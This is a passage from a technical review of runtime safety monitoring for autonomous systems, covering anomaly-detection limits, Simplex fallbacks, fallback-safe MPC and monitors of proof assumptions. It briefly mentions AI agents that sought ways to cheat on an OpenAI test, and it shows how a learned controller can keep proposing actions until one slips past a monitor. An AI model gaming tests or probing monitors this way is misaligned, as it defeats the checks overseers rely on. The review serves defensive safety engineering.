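Limiting the miss rate requires applying the ranking argument to examples of unsafe behaviour, as Feldman and colleagues do with robot runs that a person stopped. With 25 examples, the lowest possible limit is 1 in 26, or just under 4%, and it applies only to future failures that are exchangeable with the examples. A limit based on 25 flights that hit trees would not cover failures caused by a software update that cuts the motors in mid-air.

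The examples therefore act as a fault model, and part of the specification problem returns. This is easier than listing faults, since people can recognise unsafe behaviour without knowing its cause. But somebody still has to obtain the examples, and Römer and colleagues point out that producing failures can endanger a robot and its surroundings.

### Impossibility results

Normal data alone is generally not enough to guarantee a limit on misses, however good the detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) examine this problem in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, where out-of-distribution detection means recognising data unlike the data a model was trained on. They prove that every anomaly score does no better than chance against some kinds of abnormal data, even if the detector knows the distribution of normal data perfectly. The proof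 requires that different observations can share the same score, as they normally do when one number summarises many measurements.

Their example uses two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that vary independently around zero with the same bell-curve noise. The probability density depends only on the distance from the centre, so a detector that uses density as its score sees only that distance. Now suppose a fault makes the two measurements always equal, with a common value $z$ such that

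$$z^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2).$$

All the points now lie on a diagonal line, but their distances from the centre have the same distribution as before, so the detector raises alarms equally often with and without the fault.

Someone who saw 100 of these points together would notice the line immediately, but the theorem covers detectors that judge one observation at a time. Engineers can expose this fault by treating a block of 100 readings as a single observation. The theorem then applies to the blocks, and some other fault will leave their scores unchanged.

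Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can be free of errors if abnormal data can coincide with normal data. However, they don't think this explains the best-known failures of density models, in which a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles rates pictures of house numbers as more probable. Even a very large collection of animal and vehicle photographs would not contain a house number. They blame small errors in the learned densities instead. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 abnormal ones. If a model wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the abnormal images and the rest evenly over the normal ones, each abnormal image gets a probability of $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and each normal image only $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$. The model then ranks every abnormal image above every normal one, even though it assigns 99%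 of the probability correctly.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* when an algorithm can learn to detect abnormal data. They call the problem learnable if an algorithm, given enough normal data, gets as close as desired to the best detector available for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions in a given class. If the class contains all possible pairs, this is impossible for any family of detectors that doesn't treat every observation the same way, because some abnormal distributions overlap with the normal one.

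Ruling out overlap isn't enough to solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that learning remains impossible under three further conditions:

- The family of detectors has limited flexibility. Formally, its VC dimension is finite, which means there is a largest number of points that its members can divide into normal and abnormal in every possible way.
- For every observation, some detector in the family would call it abnormal.
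- Some detector in the family accepts infinitely many observations as normal.

These conditions are mild, and ordinary neural networks of a fixed size generally meet them. A finite VC dimension is a drawback for the detector because a family with limited flexibility can't fit a boundary around every possible normal region. In most learning problems it helps, because it ensures that enough examples lead to a good answer.

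Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which learning is possible. One is when the set of possible observations is finite and the family contains almost every conceivable detector. Digital sensors have finitely many readings, but ten 16-bit sensors allow about $10^{48}$ combinations, so this offers little practical help. When there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, learning is possible if and only if, for each of them, a single detector can do nearly as well as possible on the normal data and on every kind of abnormal data that might accompany it.

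### Assumptions that make detection possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that if engineers know only that normal and abnormal data don't overlap, learning can be impossible even with unlimited flexibility. Any finite set of recordings fits infinitely many normal distributions, and a detector conservative enough to work for all of them would reject too much normal data. But they also find additional assumptions that make learning possible. They distinguish problems in which engineers can calculate the necessary number of recordings in advance from those in which an algorithm always finishes but nobody can say beforehand how much data it will need.

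| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | Number of recordings known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between normal and abnormal data | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| A known limit on how abruptly the density of normal or abnormal data changes | Yes | Only if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| Everything between two normal points is also normal (convexity) | No, with two or more measurements | No |
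| Convexity, and normal data with a probability density | Yes | No |

When the minimum distance $\tau$ between normal and faulty observations is known, the detector accepts an observation if it lies within $\tau$ of a recorded normal one and raises an alarm otherwise. If $\tau$ is correct, the detector never misses a fault. It will raise false alarms in unrecorded normal conditions, but these become rarer as recordings accumulate. The conformal guarantee does the reverse, limiting false alarms but not misses.

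A minimum distance is an assumption about faults that engineers sometimes have good reason to make. The toy drone's proof already covers altimeter errors below 40 centimetres, so a detector only has to catch errors of 40 or more. Suppose the drone has two altimeters, each normally accurate to 5 centimetres. Their readings differ by at most 10 centimetres when both work, and by at least 35 when only one has an error of 40 or more. The detector can therefore separate the two cases, whether dust or software caused the error. But if both altimeters are wrong by the same amount, their readings agree, and the detector can't distinguish the fault from normal operation.

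The number of recordings needed can also be a problem. If engineers divide the range of each measurement into ten steps, the number of cells to fill with normal data grows from ten for one measurement to ten billion for ten measurements. Real measurements usually depend on each other, so most of those cells stay empty in normal operation, but engineers still have to record enough runs to find the cells that normal data does occupy.

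### Real faults are not chosen to evade detectors

The impossibility theorems concern the worst kinds of abnormal data, but sensor faults aren't designed to evade a detector. Physics also limits which faults can pass as normal data. A drone can't fall 66 metres in a tenth of a second, so a reading that drops that fast must be wrong. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data have convenient properties and the cases detectors meet are closer to average than to the worst.

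This is a good reply to the claim that the theorems make anomaly detection useless, but it has less force for faults that physics doesn't restrict. A software defect can produce any number, including a plausible one. Physics also doesn't prevent normal and dangerous data from overlapping, as with the Spanish power stations that absorbed too little reactive power for months. And some faults come from something that searches for gaps, such as an attacker or the AI agents that looked for ways to cheat on OpenAI's test.

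The reply also doesn't give a miss rate. If real faults are mostly easy to detect, the miss rate will be low, but calculating it would require knowing which faults occur and how often, and engineers turned to anomaly detection because they lacked that information.

### False alarms when faults are rare

Even a detector with a low miss rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one drone flight in 10,000 has a fault, and a detector catches 95% of faulty flights and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy ones. In a million flights there are 100 faults, of which it catches 95. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 healthy flights, or about 100 for every real one. The probability that a given alarm is real is

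$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094,$$

which is less than 1%.

Catching every fault would barely change this, because it would add only five real alarms. Instead, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095% for real and false alarms to be equal in number, and guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction takes more than 10,500 normal flights. At one fault per 10,000 flights, a collection that large would probably include a faulty flight. If the drone landed safely and nobody noticed the fault, that flight might well have the highest score in the collection. Its score would then be the threshold, because the false alarm rate is so low, and the detector would miss the same fault if it happened again.

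Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm could reduce false alarms. If each has the rates above and their errors are independent, together they raise about 100 false alarms in a million flights and catch about 90 of the 100 faults. But both detectors monitor the same drone in the same weather, so a gust that causes an error in one may also cause an error in the other.

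## Connecting the detector to a verified fallback

An alarm makes a system safer only if something acts on it in time. In many designs, control passes to a second controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance. Whether this works depends on how early the alarm comes and whether the fault has also damaged the second controller.

### The Simplex architecture

In runtime assurance, a primary controller operates the system without having to be proven safe, while a monitor watches the system and hands control to a verified backup when necessary. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with the rescue of an F-16 in May 2016, in which the primary controller was a student pilot. The pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force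 of gravity, and the jet dived from over 5,100 metres to under 2,500 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up with less than a kilometre to spare.

A Simplex monitor checks whether the system is about to reach a state from which the backup could no longer save it, rather than looking for faults. A car travelling at 160 kilometres an hour less than a metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no rule now from the smaller set that the backup can keep safe from then on. The monitor has to intervene before the system leaves the smaller set. To find that set, engineers often start from a condition that can last, such as a parked car, an aeroplane flying in circles or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A state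 is recoverable if the backup can get from there to such a condition without an accident.

This design copes well with unlisted faults in the primary controller. The proof holds for any command from the primary controller that the actuators can carry out, so it covers a programming mistake, a badly trained neural network and an unconscious pilot. But it assumes that the monitor's estimate of the system's state is correct. If a drone's altimeter reads zero at 66 metres, a monitor that uses the same altimeter will register the drone as landed.

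### The timing condition

After a fault, the monitor needs time to detect it, the backup needs time to take control, and the system needs time to return to a safe state. A simple rule requires

$$T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{switch}} + T_{\text{recover}} < T_{\text{unsafe}},$$

where $T_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the time from the fault until the system would reach the unsafe set if nothing intervened. The car industry's safety standard ISO 26262 divides the available time in the same way, as *Hybrid Modular Redundancy* (2023) explains.

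Suppose a drone's motors stop while it hovers at 66 metres, and the backup can restart them with a thrust of twice the drone's weight. The drone then slows down as quickly as it sped up, so stopping takes as long as the fall before the restart. Without a restart it would hit the ground after 3.7 seconds, so the rule allows about 1.8 seconds for detection and switching. This is stricter than necessary because braking also delays the impact, and the drone would just miss the ground if the motors restarted after 2.6 seconds. If it had been hovering at 10 metres, they would have to restart within 1 second. Because the time available depends on the drone's state, checking whether the system can still recover is more useful than giving the detector a fixed deadline.

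*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds such a check into a programming framework for robots. At a fixed interval $\Delta$, its monitor computes every state the robot could reach within $2\Delta$ under any commands, and switches to the safe controller if one of those states is unsafe. It looks two intervals ahead because the next check is one interval away and the safe controller may need up to another interval before it runs.

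Desai and colleagues tested this for 104 hours on a simulated drone patrolling a city. The safe controller took over and averted a possible failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the computer ran the safe controller too late. The proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the test did not ensure. The team expects a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. A more recent theorem, in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), accounts for computing and sampling delays but still assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous.

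Learned detectors can add their own delay, because an anomaly score may rise only after a fault has had a visible effect. *RESCUE* (2026) compares when a robot monitor raises its alarm with the last tested moment at which an intervention could still have rescued the task. Every monitor was too late in more than half of the runs where both times could be determined. The chance of rescue often disappeared early, so the monitors weren't necessarily slow, and the failures were all tasks that the robot didn't finish in time, not accidents. Still, a detector's miss rate would be misleading if it counted such late alarms as successes.

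### Planning a route to safety

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) combine a learned detector with a verified fallback for systems that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then replans.

Engineers first decide how much perception error the controller must tolerate. Let $x_t$ be the true state at step $t$ and $\hat{x}_t$ the neural network's estimate. The error is $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$, and a perception fault is any error outside $E$, the chosen set of tolerated errors. With a larger $E$, the fallback takes over less often, but the system has to move more cautiously even when its cameras work well.

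The fallback can't use the neural network, so it relies on a few simpler measurements, $y_t = g(x_t)$, which the proof assumes are always accurate. These may not be enough to fly a drone between buildings, but they may be enough to keep it safe once it has landed in a field. A recovery set, $X_R$, contains states in which the system can stay safe with these measurements alone. Formally, there must be a recovery policy $\pi_R$ that never lets the system leave the set:

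$$f(x, \pi_R(g(x)), w) \in X_R \quad \text{for every } x \in X_R \text{ and } w \in W.$$

As before, $f$ gives the next state and $W$ contains the allowed disturbances, but $f$ now also depends on the controller's command. For a landed drone, the recovery policy is to leave the motors off.

The controller must also be able to reach the recovery set after its vision fails, so it makes two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the network's estimates to carry out the task. The fallback plan uses only the simpler measurements and must end in the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The controller computes every state the fallback plan could lead to, given the allowed disturbances and an initial perception error within $E$, and accepts the plan only if all those states are safe.

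Both plans have to start with the same command, so after carrying it out, the system is still following the fallback plan as well as the normal one. If the monitor raises an alarm, the controller ignores the latest estimate, which may be wrong, and continues with the existing fallback plan. If there is no alarm and the estimate is good, the controller can always make a new fallback plan by taking the rest of the old one and adding a step of the recovery policy. So if a fallback plan exists at the start, and the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first perception fault, the system stays safe.

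In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road and could land safely on either side, but not on the road. One controller kept a landing on the near side possible, slowed the drone, and crossed only after finding a fallback route to the far side. Another controller looked for a landing route only after the drone's vision had failed, and the drone crash-landed on the road. A safe fallback may therefore be out of reach unless the system prepares for it during normal operation.

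### Calibrating the monitor on first faults

The proof requires the monitor to raise an alarm no later than the first perception fault, so Sinha and colleagues calibrate it on the first fault in each run. They record complete runs in which they know the true state, find the first step at which the error leaves $E$, and note the anomaly score at that step. Runs without a fault contribute no score. Let $A$ be the set of scores, so $|A|$ is the number of runs with a fault.

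They then use conformal prediction in the opposite direction from a detector calibrated on normal runs. Suppose $|A| = 49$ and the engineers set the risk parameter $d$ to 0.03. If no two scores are equal, the monitor raises an alarm whenever the current score is above the second-lowest of the 49. By the same ranking argument as for normal runs, the monitor misses the next first fault only if its score is one of the two lowest of 50, which has a probability of 4%.

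The guarantee limits misses, but nothing limits false alarms. A detector with random scores would satisfy it, but would raise an alarm at about 96% of steps. The system therefore needs a good anomaly score to be useful, but not to be safe.

### The end-to-end guarantee

Combining the planner with the monitor gives a limit on the risk of the whole system:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; 1 - d - \frac{1}{|A|+1} - \mathrm{TV}.$$

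"Safe" means that the system stays within its limits for the whole run. The first deduction, $d$, is the risk parameter that the engineers chose, and the second accounts for the limited number of recorded faults. TV is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. One distribution describes the true state, the estimate and the anomaly score at the first fault during calibration, and the other describes them in service. With $d = 0.03$ and $|A| = 49$,

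$$\Pr(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; 1 - 0.03 - 0.02 - \mathrm{TV} = 0.95 - \mathrm{TV}.$$

If conditions in service match those during calibration, TV is zero and the system is safe with at least 95% probability. This holds even if every run contains a perception fault. If one run in ten does, at most 0.5% of runs become unsafe.

To guarantee a risk limit of 5% without raising an alarm at every step, engineers need at least 20 calibration runs with a fault. For a limit of one in a million, they need at least a million. The planner can keep the system safe during these runs if a supervisor with access to the true state, for example from precise positioning equipment, triggers the fallback as soon as the error leaves $E$.

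A perception fault is any error outside $E$, whatever its cause, so engineers don't have to list causes such as rain, a dirty lens or a faulty software update in advance. Fault models that limit the size of a disturbance don't need such a list either, but they require the system to withstand every error within the limit. Fallback-Safe MPC covers errors of any size, as long as the monitor detects them.

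But a new kind of fault can make TV large. If 10% of the faults in service are of a kind that never occurred during calibration, TV can be as high as 0.1, which lowers the guarantee to 85%. If all of them are new, TV can be 1, and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The detector may still catch such faults, but engineers can't calculate how often. They also can't estimate TV beforehand, because that would require data on faults they haven't seen. The method lets engineers define a fault without listing its causes, but the guarantee still depends on which causes were present during calibration.

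### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested the method in a realistic flight simulator on an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In the test, the weather could turn to rain or snow at a random moment, which made the network's estimates so poor that the aircraft could run off the runway.

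The aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The controller tolerated errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. The fallback braked the aircraft to a stop using only the speed sensor, which always worked. The anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the clear-morning images.

The monitor was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 others. The miss rate stayed within the proven limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms at a 5% risk level. At a 10% risk level, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the interrupted runs would have ended in failure if the aircraft had continued. The other interruptions were unnecessary, and the method cannot resume normal operation after an interruption.

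This is strong evidence that the method works when calibration covers the test conditions. Rain and snow were new to the perception network, but the monitor's calibration runs included them. The team drew the test weather from the same distribution as the calibration weather, so the total variation distance between the two was zero by design. The experiment doesn't show how the method would handle a fault that was also new to the monitor, such as a cracked lens.

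### Faults that also disable the fallback

The guarantee assumes that the fallback's measurements stay accurate. If 2% of runs include a fault that corrupts both the camera and the speed sensor, the 95% guarantee falls to 93%, and a better anomaly detector can't restore it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that use AI, warns more generally that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the fallback.

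Shared software can also be a common cause of failure. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the monitor run correctly in every cycle. If they share an operating system with the primary controller, one fault there can stop all three.

The MK30 drones fell after a false altitude reading, and a backup controller that used the same reading could also have cut the motors. Contact switches like those on the drone's predecessor would give the backup more independent information, because a lidar defect can't trigger them.

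Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out how much independent information a monitor needs when an attacker can falsify some of its measurements. The paper concerns mobile phone networks, but the argument is general. If an attacker controls up to $q$ measurements and there is no noise, the measurements left after removing any $2q$ must still determine whether the system is safe. A drone that must withstand one false altimeter therefore needs at least three altimeters. If the sensors the attacker can't reach are enough to determine whether the system is safe, the monitor can tolerate false readings from all the others.

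When the sensors can't distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one, no monitor can solve the problem by itself. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider an action that is safe in one state and dangerous in another. Let $p$ be the probability that a monitor allows it in the dangerous state, $q$ the probability that it blocks it in the safe state, and TV the distance between the distributions of sensor data in the two states. Then

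$$p + q + \mathrm{TV} \ge 1.$$

If the sensor data are identical in both states, TV is zero, so a monitor that allows an action at most 5% of the time when it is dangerous must block it at least 95% of the time when it is safe. The system can avoid this trade-off by taking a different action that is safe in both states. For example, if a drone's sensors can't distinguish being on the ground from being at 66 metres, it can keep its propellers running until they can.

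### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Engineers have traditionally verified the fallback before operation, but some researchers now generate or choose it during operation. An early step was *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), which replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks at runtime. A review, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), describes two systems that use large pretrained AI models. AESOP uses them to select a fallback, and FORTRESS uses them to create new ones. This could help in situations for which nobody prepared a fallback. However, FORTRESS classifies a new fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure state, so its safety still depends on which failures people already know about.

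A learned controller can also keep proposing actions until one passes the monitor's test. Wan and colleagues show that this can defeat a monitor that tests each action separately. If the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts at least one of ten dangerous actions is 40%, and for fifty it is 92%. Wan and colleagues recommend that the monitor first compute the full set of acceptable actions. If the probability that this set contains any dangerous action is low enough, engineers can replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. They can't do the same with the perception network in Fallback-Safe MPC, because a new network may make different errors and so change TV.

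Other recent tests show how often a fallback fails after a correct alarm. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of these faults because they didn't make a collision more likely. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same as without a monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73%. In the remaining failures, the fallback took over but could not save the mission because it could only keep the car in its lane and slow it down.

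A fallback can also take over too often. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) recommends that developers report how often the fallback takes over alongside the collision rate, since a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. The paper's design assumes that a verified emergency stop is always available, which is reasonable for a warehouse robot but not for a drone in the air.

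*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tries to avoid interrupting the drive by correcting the perception system's output as the car moves. The uncorrected system was safe in 9 of 54 simulated driving scenarios. The corrected system was safe in those 9 and in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the perception errors fell outside the range that the researchers had estimated from data, so the safety theorem did not apply.

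## Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A verification assumption is a condition on the system or its surroundings that must hold for a proof to establish anything. If all the assumptions of a safety proof hold, the system is safe even when an unlisted fault has occurred, so engineers can monitor the assumptions instead of looking for faults. Engineers wrote down a finite list of assumptions to carry out the proof, whereas the number of possible faults may be unlimited.

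For example, one check on the toy drone's 40-centimetre limit for altimeter errors would cover dust, rain and faulty software updates. Monitoring assumptions can also catch problems that an anomaly detector classifies as normal, such as the Spanish generators' long-standing shortfall in reactive power. A monitor that compared each generator's output with its obligation would have flagged it from the start.

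Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe an assumption as the link between a proof about a model and a fact about a real system:

$$(\text{the model is safe}) \;\wedge\; (\text{the assumptions hold}) \;\Rightarrow\; (\text{the real system is safe}).$$

A broken assumption removes the proof's guarantee, but the system may still be safe, so even a monitor that detects broken assumptions perfectly will raise some unnecessary alarms.

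The simplest monitor compares each step of the real system with the model. If the model allows the next states $f(x,w)$ for disturbances $w$ in the set $W$, the monitor checks whether

$$x_{t+1} \in \{\, f(x_t,w) : w \in W \,\}.$$

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives runtime checks from a verified model and proves them correct. If a check fails, the system has done something the proof did not cover. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares these checks to Simplex monitors, except that ModelPlex's checks test the whole model, including its physics, and not only the controller's decisions.

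This works well when the monitor can measure the state and the model sets hard limits. But often the sensors give only partial evidence about an assumption, or the model is probabilistic and rules out very little.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, deal with partial evidence in three steps:

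1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write a logical formula that guarantees safety whenever it is true.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, given the observations so far. This estimate is the monitor's confidence.
3. Combine the confidences according to the formula.

Suppose a drone's proof requires calm air and at least one accurate altimeter out of two. If the monitors' confidence is 0.9 for calm air and 0.8 for each altimeter, and the assumptions are independent, the combined confidence is

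$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2 \times 0.2) = 0.864.$$

The result is useful only if the individual confidences are realistic. A monitor is well calibrated if, among all the moments when its confidence is 0.8, the assumption holds 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and reality. Overconfidence is more dangerous than excessive caution, so Ruchkin and colleagues also define a conservative calibration error, which is the largest overestimate:

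$$\mathrm{CCE} = \max_p \,\bigl[\, p - \Pr(A \mid M = p) \,\bigr].$$

Here $M$ is the monitor's confidence and $A$ is the event that the assumption holds. If an assumption holds only 65% of the time when the confidence is 0.8, the CCE is at least 0.15. A CCE of zero or less means the monitor never overestimates the probability that the assumption holds. Engineers reduce these errors by adjusting the monitors using recorded runs in which they know whether each assumption held, and they can penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence.

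Confidence in the assumptions predicts safety only if breaking them usually leads to an accident. Ruchkin and colleagues call assumptions safety-relevant up to a bound $e$ if runs that break them are safe with probability at most $e$. They define the same property for the model, using the real system's runs that the model can't reproduce. Let $e_1$ be the bound for the model, $e_2$ the bound for the assumptions, and $e_3$ the combined monitor's expected calibration error for the assumptions. As a predictor of safety, the monitor then has an expected calibration error of at most

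$$e_1 + e_2 + e_3.$$

The limit on overconfidence holds without $e_1$ or $e_2$. If the system sometimes survives a broken assumption, it is safer than the monitor's confidence suggests, and that error is harmless.

However, combining monitors can create overconfidence. Ruchkin and colleagues multiply the monitors' confidences when two assumptions must both hold. Their bound allows the product to be too high by up to 0.25, even if both monitors are perfectly calibrated.

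### A car on a hill and a vehicle under water

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks. In one, an underpowered car had to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps, after driving up the opposite slope to gain speed. In the other, an underwater vehicle had to turn sharply and then stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline. They recorded 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle.

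Each proof made two assumptions, one about the system's state, such as the vehicle's position and heading, and one that the system moved as the model predicted. The researchers sometimes broke the motion assumption by making the car's hill steeper or, with 33% probability, jamming one of the vehicle's fins. When either assumption failed, the car was safe only 18% of the time and the vehicle only 6%, so a failed assumption was a good indicator of danger.

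The table gives each monitor's AUROC for predicting safety, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Monitor | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State assumption only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Motion assumption only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The car's state monitor detected almost perfectly whether its own assumption held (AUROC 0.99), but it couldn't detect a steeper hill. The Bayesian combination did best on the vehicle, but it needs recordings of both monitors running together, whereas engineers can develop the monitors for the product combination separately.

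The product overestimated the chance of safety by up to 0.18 in both studies. Penalising overconfidence more heavily removed the overestimate for the vehicle but hardly changed it for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

They consider it an advantage that the method doesn't need a complete list of hazards. The jammed-fin result partly supports this, because the motion monitor contained no description of fins and only checked whether the vehicle moved as predicted. But they calibrated the monitors on half the runs and tested them on the other half, and both halves included jammed fins. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well calibrated the monitors would be for a kind of fault missing from the calibration runs.

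### Scoring a model's predictions

A probabilistic model is harder to check because a single observation rarely contradicts it. Suppose a robot's safety proof assumes that each step succeeds with probability 0.9. One failed step is consistent with that assumption, but thirty failures in a hundred steps are evidence against it.

Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, measure how well a model predicts the system's next state. One of their measures is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. For the robot, a successful step scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ and a failed one scores $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$. If the model is right, the average is

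$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 1.62 = 0.18.$$

If steps really succeed with probability 0.7, the average rises to 0.50.

A correct model can still have a high score. A perfect model of a fair coin also scores 0.50, because nobody can predict a coin any better. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also compare the model's score with a reference model's. A model that gives the robot's steps a success probability of 0.7 would score 0.42 on the same observations, so it is the better model.

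Because the monitor observes only a sample of the system's behaviour, it reports a range for the true average score. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if it is calculated once, at a time chosen in advance. If the monitor recalculated it after every step, some interval would eventually miss the true value. Henzinger and colleagues use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals with at least a 95% probability that every one contains the true value.

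They tested the comparison on eight standard probabilistic models by corrupting each one and using the original as the reference. When they inverted the probabilities, so that unlikely events became likely, the monitor identified the worse model after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they added only random noise, it took 71 to 105 observations in five cases and reached no decision within 1,000 in the other three. In practice, engineers wouldn't have the true system as a reference.

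Some errors in a model have no effect on safety. In one of Henzinger and colleagues' examples, the model contains a group of safe states that the system can never leave, but the real system makes two transitions that the model excludes. One leads to another state in the group and is harmless. The other leads out of the group and reduces the probability of staying safe from 0.9 to zero. A plain average counts both errors equally, so the researchers let engineers give more weight to transitions that matter. They don't have a general method for deriving the weights from a safety requirement.

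### Betting against the model

Another way to test a model is to imagine a gambler who bets against it. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all their wealth on every step. The bets must be fair, meaning that if the model is right, no bet increases the gambler's expected wealth. A large gain is therefore evidence against the model. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm.

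This limit holds however long the monitor runs. Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$, and the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 100. If the model is right, the expected wealth can't exceed 1 under any stopping rule. It would exceed 1 if the gambler had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the chance is at most 1%. This result is known as Ville's inequality. A conventional 1% test repeated after every step risks a false alarm each time and will eventually raise one. Unlike a conformal threshold, the bet needs no recordings of normal runs, because the model defines what is normal.

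In the robot example, the model gives each step a 0.9 probability of success. A gambler who believes that the true value is 0.7 multiplies the wealth by the ratio of the two probabilities for whatever happens:

- After a success, the wealth is multiplied by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$.
- After a failure, the wealth is multiplied by $0.3/0.1 = 3$.

The bet is fair, because under the model the expected multiplier is $0.9 \times 0.7/0.9 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1$. If the true probability is 0.7, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

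$$g = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 0.154$$

per step. The unit of this growth is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The alarm requires $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, so it comes after about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{g} = \frac{4.6}{0.154} \approx 30$$

steps on average. (The exact average is slightly higher because the last failure usually takes the wealth past 100.) Reducing the false alarm limit from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the time, to 60 steps. *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) proves a similar relationship for sets of Markov models, in which the next state depends only on the current one. For very small $\alpha$, the expected detection time is at most about $\ln(1/\alpha)$ divided by a measure of how far the real system is from the set.

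Small errors take much longer to detect. If the true probability is 0.85 and the gambler bets on that value, the alarm takes about 376 steps. If the gambler bets on 0.7 instead, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.049 nats per step on average, so the wealth shrinks in the long run and will probably never reach 100. Choosing a bet therefore means guessing what might go wrong. Kurečka and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the starting money among 300 bets, which delays the alarm only slightly. If half the money in the example is on 0.7 and that value is correct, that half must grow to 200 times its size to reach 100 by itself. This takes only four or five steps more than if all the money were on 0.7.

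The alarm also takes longer when a fault begins late. While the model is right, the gambler who bets on 0.7 loses an average of 0.116 nats per step. After 1,000 healthy steps almost no money is left, and if the success probability then drops to 0.7, the alarm takes about 790 steps instead of 30. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) keep some of the starting money in reserve to start new bets at intervals. A new bet with a thousandth of the original money, placed just as the fault begins, would raise the alarm after about 75 steps.

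### Testing a set of models

A model fitted to limited data is never exactly right, so with enough observations this test would reject almost any model. Kurečka and colleagues therefore test whether the real system lies outside a whole set of models. Each bet must be fair under every model in the set. If the robot's proof covers every success probability from 0.85 to 0.95, the gambler must bet against 0.85, the value closest to 0.7. The growth falls to 0.072 nats per step, and the alarm takes about 64 steps instead of 30. A proof that covers more possibilities is less likely to have a false assumption, but a monitor takes longer to detect one.

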